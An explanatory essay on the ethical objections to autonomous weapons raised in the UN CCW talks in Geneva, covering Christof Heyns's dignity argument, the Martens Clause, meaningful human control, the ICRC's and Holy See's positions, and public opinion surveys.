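# Human dignity and the ethical objections to machine killing in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

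## What are the Geneva talks, and what makes an objection to autonomous weapons ethical?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the discussion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, and whether a machine could follow its rules on whom and what an army may attack. Some participants object on ethical grounds, holding that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it could obey those rules perfectly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised the issue in a 2013 report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body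 that promotes IHL, and the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, have since presented their own ethical arguments to states.

### The treaty and the talks

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it took effect in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions, such as how to join and how to add new rules. The restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. Any member may propose a further protocol. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026)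 asks for one on autonomous weapons and cites the laser protocol as a precedent, since states agreed on it before the lasers came into wide use.

A state that joins the CCW becomes a High Contracting Party. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 of them, including the Holy See. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party formally objects, and a few governments can block what nearly all the others want. The Japan Times (2021) reported that at the December 2021 review conference, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any progress towards binding rules on autonomous weapons.

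Consensus also affects wording. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the US delegation insisted on dropping "human control" as a stand-alone term from a 2019 report, although most states used it. A text that the CCW adopts therefore contains only what every government could accept, and an idea may be missing only because one delegation refused it.

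The wider debate began to grow rapidly in November 2012. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso notes that in that month the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, and Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report calling for a ban. Heyns's report followed in 2013. Later that year the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

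The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. All parties, observer states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so no government had to concede in advance that the result would be a treaty. The Chair circulated successive drafts, called the "rolling text". According to a United Nations transcript, he later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

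### How a weapon picks its own target

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user does not choose the specific object or person the weapon hits, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike.

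Some loitering munitions work this way. These are armed drones that stay over an area for a long time, searching for something to attack. Suppose a crew launches one programmed to recognise the signal of an enemy air-defence radar. The drone later detects a matching signal and dives at the source. The crew chose the area and the type of target, but the drone's detection of the signal determined which radar it attacked and when.

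The ICRC's definition covers older weapons as well as recent ones, and it doesn't require artificial intelligence. It includes the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and also landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It excludes drones that only steer themselves and software that recommends targets to a human. The CCW uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applies it to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

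Most autonomous weapons in use today fire at missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present and with an operator who can intervene. Few people object in principle to a machine that shoots down a rocket. The ethical objections apply to weapons whose target profile describes a person and, to a lesser degree, to weapons that strike occupied vehicles or buildings.

### Testing the objections against a perfect machine

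Many objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning that better technology could remove them. IHL forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's status can change in seconds, and a weapon that relies on a generalised target profile may miss the change. Enemies can also hack or deceive a weapon's sensors. These problems are serious reasons to restrict existing weapons.

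An objection in principle would stand even if the weapon complied fully with the law. One way to identify such objections is to imagine a machine that obeys IHL better than any soldier. It never mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it recognises surrender, and it holds fire when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It kills only people whom a soldier could lawfully have killed.

No such machine exists, but Russia and the United States told the GGE in 2019 that LAWS could improve the implementation of IHL, for example through greater precision, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report. The ICRC answers that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reply to a prediction about real weapons, but it does not answer the thought experiment, which assumes that the machine performs as described.

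In the ICRC's reading, IHL binds human beings, and a commander's judgement about whether an attack is lawful cannot pass to a machine. If so, a machine cannot strictly obey the law. It can only carry out strikes that a conscientious commander would have found lawful. The ICRC's point counts even against a machine that did this perfectly, but it is a claim about present law, which states could in theory change. An objection is ethical in the sense that matters here if it would still apply after such a change.

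Under this test, the worry about accountability has a legal part and a moral part. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the legal part in *Filling the Empty Box*. A machine might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, while no commander, operator or programmer had the intention or knowledge required for a criminal conviction. This gap is contingent, because there would be nothing to prosecute if the machine committed no violations. The moral part is whether a person should have to make the decision to kill, and answer for it, even when the killing is lawful. Better engineering does not settle that question. Fears that armed groups will acquire and misuse the weapons fall outside the test, since they concern who has the weapons and how they are used.

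The objections that remain fall into three families.

One family of objections concerns the dignity of the person killed. Human dignity is the equal and inherent worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object. On this view, using a machine to match people to a target profile treats them as data. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that it rules out in advance any appeal by those targeted to the shared humanity of the people on the other side.

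Another group of objections concerns who does the killing. On this view, the decision to take a life should be made by a moral agent, someone who can understand its gravity, refrain, and bear responsibility afterwards. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria, Brazil and Mexico took this position at the GGE in 2019. The three states complained that the talks neglected ethics, which in their view requires direct human agency in decisions to use force.

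The third family of objections appeals to public conscience, meaning moral convictions that people widely share. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points to religious leaders, scientists, governments and members of the public who have spoken against delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. This objection passes the test less securely than the other two because it rests on what people believe, and they might change their minds if the perfect machine spared many civilians.

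### The Martens Clause

Public conscience has a place in the debate partly because treaties mention it. The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, provides that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, on an ICRC blog (2017), traces it from the preambles of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. The clause protects combatants as well as civilians, which matters because a machine that followed the law would mostly target combatants.

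Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. *Heed the Call* (2018), in which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue for a ban, acknowledges three readings. The clause may only restate customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe themselves legally bound. Public revulsion at a weapon would then have no legal effect until a customary rule reflected it. The clause may instead be an aid to interpretation, so that governments and courts should give an unclear rule its more humane meaning. Or it may be an independent source of law, which would make a weapon unlawful solely because it offends against humanity or public conscience.

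In its statement to the UN meeting, Human Rights Watch maintains that the clause "creates a legal obligation to take into account ethical concerns". A government could meet that obligation, find the concerns outweighed, and still buy the weapon. In 2019 the organisation made a much stronger claim to the GGE, that LAWS would breach the clause because they would be incompatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. This claim depends on two things that the weaker one does not, the independent-source reading and some way of establishing what the public conscience requires.

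A sceptic can reply that the clause only fills gaps in treaty law, and that there may be no gap here because states agree that IHL already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban answer that no treaty addresses these weapons specifically, and Human Rights Watch describes a new treaty as the way to close the gap that triggers the clause. But this answer is risky for them, because if states one day agreed on a permissive protocol, it would be harder to invoke the clause against whatever the protocol allowed.

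### Meaningful human control

Legal and ethical critics of autonomous weapons both demand that weapons stay under "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it succeeded because it is easy to understand and usefully vague, and because it lets diplomats avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also call it "little more than an empty box" as of 2019. Australia and the United States distrusted the word "control" because they thought it could be read in contradictory ways, and the US preferred "human judgement". The GGE on LAWS combined the two terms in its December 2025 draft as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

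To give the phrase content, Amoroso and Tamburrini assign human control three jobs, which correspond to the arguments for it. It should catch malfunctions before they kill protected people. It should make it possible to hold someone responsible when a weapon breaks the law. And it should ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. They then adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, running from most human control to least:

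1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human supervisor can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without human involvement after activation.

Their default is one of the top two levels, with exceptions that states would have to agree on. A human veto (level 4) may be enough for a purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. They want at least human approval (level 3) for the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot at the border with the North, even where no civilians are present, so that someone can check whether the person it is targeting has surrendered or is wounded.

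The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* likewise treats the law as a minimum and ethics as a further consideration in deciding how much control people must keep. The perfect machine shows why law and ethics can require different amounts of control. With such a machine, there are no errors for a supervisor to catch and no crimes for a court to trace, so of the three jobs only moral agency is left. People who want human control for the sake of legal compliance can therefore accept less of it as the machines improve, while those who object in principle can't.

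The disagreement is sharpest over control at the planning stage, an approach that Amoroso and Tamburrini associate with the Netherlands. Suppose a commander approves an area and a target profile in the morning, and in the afternoon a loitering munition finds a man who fits the profile and kills him. The commander decided to use the weapon, but it is much less clear whether anyone decided to kill that man, which is the question that matters to those who object in principle.

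## Does being killed by a machine violate human dignity?

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who raised the dignity objection with states, asked two questions about autonomous weapons, which he later shortened to "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

Heyns used "can they do it?" to mean whether machines can follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers. In his 2017 article *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he answered that they sometimes could. He called human compliance with these laws "appallingly low", and he took seriously the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that machines could save civilian lives. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Heyns doubted that software could judge whether the expected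 harm to civilians was excessive, but he expected machines to comply with the law in more and more situations.

The question "Should they do it?" concerns people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) told the Human Rights Council that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it. At a CCW meeting in 2014, he called campaigners' emphasis on civilian casualties one-sided, because the right to dignity mainly protects the person targeted. That talk appears in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter of UN papers by him and his predecessor.

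### The argument in steps

Heyns makes this argument across his report, talks and article, though he never numbered its premises. He calls a weapon "fully autonomous" when people have no meaningful control over it.

1. Every person has dignity, so others must treat them as a separate and irreplaceable individual, never as a mere object.
2. People whom the law allows an army to kill keep their dignity, although they have lost their protection from attack.
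3. Killing someone respects their dignity only if a human being has considered whether this attack is necessary and accepts responsibility for it.
4. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what a life is worth.
5. When a fully autonomous weapon attacks, no human has done it either. Whoever programmed or launched the weapon decided in advance, without knowing the circumstances.
6. A fully autonomous weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is.
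7. Saving lives through better targeting does not justify that violation.
8. States should therefore ban fully autonomous weapons.

Some writers take premise 1 from Immanuel Kant. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that programming a robot to kill, unlike an accident involving a machine, abandons the concept of human dignity. For premise 2, Heyns pointed to the law on executions, under which a state may not behead even a prisoner lawfully sentenced to death.

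Premise 3 needs the most support, and Heyns defended it in several ways. In 2013 he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality", meaning that they cannot grasp the value of a life and have none of their own to lose. When he presented the report, he told the council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. In April 2016 he told the CCW's parties that people in the weapons' sights "become zeros and ones". He also argued that a person targeted by a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

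That last point depends on what soldiers do beyond obeying the law. Heyns wrote that, until now, an attack has had to be legal and a human being has also had to think it warranted. Some soldiers hold back from a legal attack because they think it unwarranted. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. A machine programmed to use all the force the law allows would have shot the bomber down.

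Premise 5 rests on an analogy with mandatory death sentences. These are widely held to violate the right to life, because a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider the particular case. Heyns thought programming a weapon to kill whoever fits a profile was the same kind of decision. The analogy is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledged, the laws of war let commanders attack people by category. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier without first judging whether he poses an immediate threat.

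Heyns also held that the weapons damage the dignity of the people who use them, because those people are no longer acting as moral agents. He reported a related argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro, based on the right to life. International law forbids "arbitrary" killing, and Asaro argues that IHL implicitly requires that a human make the decision to use lethal force. If he is right, a killing without such a decision is arbitrary even when the target was lawful.

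### From a moratorium to a ban

In 2013 Heyns recommended that every state declare a moratorium, rather than a ban, on at least the testing, production, transfer and use of the weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. He had not yet decided what should be done if the weapons turned out to save lives. In his 2014 talk he saw no quick answer to a conflict between the right to life and the right to dignity, and he declined to rank one above the other.

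With the idea of meaningful human control, he could now distinguish acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. In April 2015 he told a CCW meeting that autonomous weapons were acceptable only as "good tools", meaning that people used them to pursue their own objectives and that the targeting was at least as accurate as a human's. He concluded that people would have to forgo fully autonomous weapons even if they could save lives. A year later he told the CCW's parties that weapons without meaningful human control should be banned in policing as well as in war, but that weapons under such control raised no unique human rights concerns.

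His standard of control was fairly permissive. In one of his examples, police snipers' rifles are linked to a computer that fires them all at once when every sniper has a clear shot at a hostage-taker. People have chosen each target, even though the computer fires the shots. He thought a weapon sent into a building to find a particular commander might also qualify, if a human had identified him and the strike came soon after launch. By 2017 he could foresee that programming a weapon would be enough, provided that people had a real opportunity to override it. These concessions make his position easier to defend, but they also cast serious doubt on premise 5, because they accept that a human decision made in advance is sometimes good enough. Heyns never said exactly how recent or specific that decision has to be.

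### Four deaths

Imagine an enemy soldier whom the law allows the other side to kill, and four ways he might die, all equally quick.

- A sniper watches him through a scope for a minute and fires.
- An officer orders a barrage on a wood where scouts have reported troops. A shell kills the soldier, and nobody on the gun crew ever sees him.
- He steps on a landmine that a patrol buried three weeks earlier.
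- A drone launched that morning is searching several square kilometres for a profile made up of body heat, movement and the outline of a rifle. In the afternoon its sensors register a match, and it dives.

The table sets out which of these deaths each version of the dignity claim condemns.

| What dignity requires | Sniper | Shell | Landmine | Drone | Only the drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moral agent decides on this attack | Allowed | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned | No |
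| No computer matches the person to a profile | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Condemned | Yes |
| The killer attends to the target as an individual | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned | No |
| The target can appeal for mercy | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned | No |
| Some human might still hold back | Allowed | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned | No |

The officer satisfies the first version because he knows what shells do to people and ordered this barrage on this wood today. The patrol that buried the mine did not know who would step on it or when. The drone's crew knew more, since they had chosen a target profile, but they did not decide on this attack either. Heyns accepted the comparison with landmines and wrote that the machines' lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons for banning mines. The history of the ban only partly supports him. Rosert and Sauer,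 in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, describe how campaigners used the principle of distinction to stigmatise mines, and a drone that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians would not be open to that objection.

Heyns's language about zeros and ones, taken literally, is the only version of the objection that singles out the drone, but it is also the hardest to defend. A landmine's pressure plate registers only a weight, which is less than the drone's software detects about its target. If the sniper uses a digital thermal sight, his target is also a pattern of data, and it would be odd to think that this alone makes the killing worse. The objection must then be that no person interprets the data, which brings back the requirement of a moral agent. If "data" instead means that the target is interchangeable with others, the shell is just as bad, because the officer knew only a map reference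 and a rough number of troops, and even the sniper may see only a uniform.

The argument from mercy has a similar problem. A soldier might drop his rifle in view of a sniper, but under shellfire he has nobody to plead with. Heyns conceded that many targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone, but argued that they can still hope, because the possibility of mercy has never been completely excluded. Shelling barely meets this standard, since the officer could have called off the barrage, but nobody can decide to hold back once a mine is buried or a drone is out of contact. Engineers could program the drone to recognise raised hands, but it would then be applying the rule on surrender, which is different from sparing someone it was allowed to kill.

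*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban have failed to agree on a property that all and only these weapons have and that is always inconsistent with dignity. The requirement that only these weapons have the property is too strict, because an argument against autonomous weapons loses nothing if it also condemns landmines, which many states have already given up. Condemning artillery would be a much more serious problem, because it would rule out a large part of ordinary warfare. The versions about moral agency and human restraint are therefore the best available, but they do not condemn every autonomous weapon. If the officer sent the drone into that same wood for two minutes, with orders to strike the troops his scouts had just reported, its use would be much closer to the barrage than to the mine.

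### The criticisms and the replies

Critics of the dignity objection have stressed that autonomous weapons resemble older ones. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concluded that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, made the broadest case against the objections. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, respond to two of his examples. One is "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. That is a good answer, and it also applies to the artillery officer. The other example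 is CAPTOR, an American sea mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. To this they can reply only that newer weapons will use AI to identify targets on much broader criteria and with more autonomy, which is a difference of degree.

A second criticism is that human killers are often worse. Soldiers kill out of hatred, fear and revenge, and it is hard to see how a man shot by someone who despises him has died with more dignity than one killed by a drone. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no negative emotions. Schwarz and Renic reply that the objection doesn't depend on soldiers being good. Their concern is that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Heyns had granted in 2013 that soldiers bring "a capacity for depravity" to war, but added that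 they can also show compassion.

The replies work if a human decision is necessary but not sufficient for a dignified death. The hate-filled killing is then wrong for a different reason. But defenders still have to explain what the human adds. Lim (2019) argues that the capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and these machines. Understanding is a more plausible difference, though it may not be sufficient either. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* concludes that killing by machines without consciousness undermines norms that are important to us but does not necessarily violate dignity.

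The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) calls the moral concept of dignity tenuous and its historical roots remarkably shallow. If so, dignity may be too vague to guide law. Heyns, however, argued that it is already a legal right. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects it explicitly, and courts apply it. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the dignity of those on board. The ruling shows that judges can apply the concept, but it does not show that dignity limits how an army may kill an enemy soldier with a drone in war, because the passengers were innocent people whom the state would have killed to save others. Heyns also admitted that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no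 separate right to dignity.

Because the concept of dignity is vague, opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how much to rely on it. Amanda Sharkey thinks it unwise to rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer want to put it first, because if a campaign objects mainly that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, the weapons become acceptable once machines can.

Another criticism concerns premise 5. Heller argues that saying machines "decide" to kill treats them as people, when a human programs the weapon and determines what kinds of targets it will attack. At the 2016 session where Heyns spoke, the United States made the related point that ethical conduct depends less on the nature of a technology than on how humans use it (Acheson 2016, *Out from the shadows*). Schwarz and Renic reply that the dignity objection concerns the loss of a role that humans used to fill, and does not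 assume that machines decide as people do. They also quote Heller's admission that nobody can know in advance every target such a weapon will engage, and they doubt that programming it involves the same judgement as a decision made in the moment.

The four deaths suggest that both sides are partly right. An officer who orders a barrage does not know whom it will kill, so the drone killing cannot violate dignity merely because the crew did not know the victim's identity. But the officer knows roughly what is happening in the wood when he gives the order, whereas a crew whose drone has been searching for hours does not. The longer and wider the search, the less the crew's decision covers the particular killing. This criticism therefore defeats a dignity argument against all autonomous weapons, but not one against weapons that search for people over large areas for long periods.

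The hardest criticism to answer is that refusing a more accurate machine leads to more deaths. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants. He does not claim that they always would, and he argues that a state should use one only where it can prove that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

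Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will outperform soldiers "an article of faith". They note that Heller's evidence included a figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons, which came from a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls. Heller accepts that companies exaggerate, but replies that soldiers are biased and error-prone too, and that armies will find machines easier to improve. He argues that critics who object only because the weapons are inaccurate should change their minds when the weapons improve, and that those who would still object must accept the additional deaths that would result from not using them.

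Heyns accepted them. He compared fully autonomous weapons to torture, which human rights law forbids even when it might save lives, and argued that the right to life protects a dignified life rather than mere survival. In 2015 he added that letting uncontrolled machines kill some people to save others uses the first group as a means to an end. That charge is hard to sustain against the perfect machine, because the enemy soldier is a lawful target whether or not any civilians benefit, and a sniper would have killed him for the same reason. Torture also inflicts a grave harm that its victim would otherwise have escaped. The soldier in the wood dies in either case, so the loss of dignity lies entirely in how, or whether, someone decided on his death. Anyone who puts avoiding that loss above the lives of civilians whom a less accurate weapon would kill must give it very great weight.

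Heyns made one reply based on the number of lives lost. He argued that if manufacturers set the machines to use all the force the law permits, the machines will kill enemy soldiers whom a human would have spared. A fair comparison would subtract those deaths from the civilian lives saved. He gave Stigler as an example but did not estimate how often soldiers show such restraint.

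## What ethical case did the Red Cross and the Holy See put to states?

The ICRC shares Heyns's concern for dignity, but where he began with the person killed, its ethical case starts with the person using the weapon. It holds that this person's intentions must be closely connected to each attack. The Holy See argues that a decision to kill requires moral judgement and that no machine can have it. Both want a treaty. Critics of both arguments reply that people remain responsible for the machines they deploy.

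### The ICRC's 2018 report

In August 2017 the ICRC brought fourteen independent experts to Geneva for a two-day round table. They included philosophers, roboticists, UN staff and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, published on 3 April 2018, summarises the discussion, adds further research and draws conclusions that the participants did not necessarily share. Much of the text sets out what "some" or "many" people argue. The ICRC itself concludes that ethics, as well as law, requires human control over weapons, and that the ethical problem is most acute when a weapon targets people.

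The reasoning starts from human agency, a person's capacity to act on their own intentions. A commander using an ordinary weapon might order an attack on one armoured vehicle, on a particular street corner, now. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon authorises attacks on any vehicle that matches a technical signature, somewhere within several square kilometres, during the next few hours. Arguably, that commander does not intend any specific attack. Distance and delay alone don't create this problem. A cruise missile may fly a long way, but somebody has chosen its target.

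The ICRC connects this to moral responsibility. If someone later asked why the weapon killed these particular soldiers, the army could name the cause, a match with the signature, but it might not be able to justify attacking them in those circumstances. A person at the controls could also have held fire, as the pilot Franz Stigler did.

Like the dignity objection, this argument is weaker when the mission is narrow. The ICRC accepts that a human may choose a "group of targets", and a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks crossing a valley could say she had chosen such a group.

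The ICRC reports the dignity argument that it matters how people die as well as whether they die. Past campaigns against poison gas, blinding lasers and landmines were about what those weapons did to their victims, but the objection to autonomous weapons also concerns the process that leads to a death. The ICRC extends this objection to civilians put at risk by an attack on a military target.

Unpredictability makes these problems worse, because nobody can properly intend a result they cannot foresee. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with a two-day patrol, during which the situation on the ground may change completely. It is especially worried about machine learning, because if a weapon goes on learning after testing, the tests no longer show how it will behave, and the user's intention is effectively disconnected from the outcome. But predictability alone would not settle the questions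 about agency and dignity.

The ICRC therefore bases the need for human control on both law and ethics. Commanders need enough control to judge whether an attack is legal and to keep a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between their intention and what the weapon does. Both requirements lead to similar practical limits: a supervisor who can switch the weapon off, predictable software, and restrictions on what it targets, where it operates and for how long. Ethical concerns may justify stricter limits when the targets are people. The ICRC wrote that its combined concerns could justify limits on such weapons, "perhaps precluding" them altogether, and could also justify limits on attacks against objects when those attacks would kill people.

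### From "perhaps" to a proposed ban

Three years later, the ICRC (2021) dropped the hesitation and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its position paper quoted the "perhaps precluding" passage in a note.

By August 2026 the ICRC had drafted treaty language. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to add a paragraph "35 bis" to the group's draft report. The paragraph would prohibit developing or using any LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines.

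A second addition would allow the remaining weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to move troops, which would be excluded because it may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.

Its reasons for the ban were mostly about law and risk. It had difficulty imagining a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant danger of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also warned that police forces might start using them, probably in breach of human rights law, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. The paper mentions ethical concerns but does not repeat the argument about agency and intention.

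This probably makes the proposal easier to support, because a government can worry about a machine shooting a wounded man without holding any theory of dignity. It also weakens the case for a permanent ban, because the main reason now depends on facts that could change, while the 2018 argument did not. The ICRC told states that the draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty even without the ban.

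### Does the public conscience object?

In 2018 the ICRC also appealed to public conscience, which the Martens Clause mentions. It pointed to the doctors, scientists, veterans and religious figures whose campaigns had helped bring about earlier weapons bans. It treated opinion polls as a possible sign of public conscience but warned that the two are not the same.

When pollsters ask about these weapons in general terms, they tend to find opposition. For *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which Human Rights Watch and its fellow campaigners commissioned, Ipsos asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries whether they supported or opposed using lethal autonomous weapons systems. On average, 61% opposed it, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Of those opposed, 66% said the weapons cross a moral line.

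A newer survey, conducted in January 2026, found more acceptance. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country they gave the lowest average score to an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". However, that average was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

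The two surveys do not show that opposition collapsed in the time between them, because they covered different countries and a defence system that destroys "enemy units" sounds much milder than a lethal autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who objected to machine killing on principle gave the defence system lower scores, but a belief in AI's general benefits predicted the scores about four times as strongly.

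Experiments can test the effect of wording directly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran one online in the United States in 2015, giving respondents different descriptions of the weapons. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they were described as more effective and protecting American soldiers. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues have since run an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

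Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), warned that survey questions about autonomous weapons mix up views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist will oppose an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon. One way around this is to ask people to compare autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones. The ICRC cites a 2015 survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries in which 71% preferred their own military to use remote-controlled weapons, and 60% said they would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons than autonomous ones. The second answer is closer to the dignity objection, though some respondents may have trusted a human operator to make fewer mistakes.

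These results suggest that discomfort with machine killing is common but, for many people, not absolute. Someone who accepts the weapon when it protects soldiers may still think there is something wrong with it, but judge that the soldiers' lives matter more. Polls cannot show whether machine killing is wrong, because majorities have accepted slavery and public torture. They are more relevant to the Martens Clause, but a quick answer to an online questionnaire is poor evidence of what people would conclude after hearing both sides.

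### The Holy See's objection

The Holy See raised the subject before the CCW's first expert meeting. Its representative in Geneva told the treaty's members in the *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi* (2013) that autonomous weapons and drones posed questions of "grave ethical concern".

In a speech to the experts in May 2014, Tomasi said that machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, even if their battlefield decisions complied with IHL (Tomasi, 2014, *Archbishop Tomasi*). He said such decisions call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He accepted that soldiers often fail to show these qualities in the heat of war, but thought that a natural aversion to killing sometimes leads them to show mercy. He argued that an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon within the law, would not be enough even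 if it worked.

He also argued, independently of this principle, that other countries would copy the weapons and that governments that risked no casualties of their own would find it politically easier to go to war. That November, in the *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014), he said that the issue was larger than the CCW, which focuses on IHL, and that a purely military view of it would be "artificially reductive".

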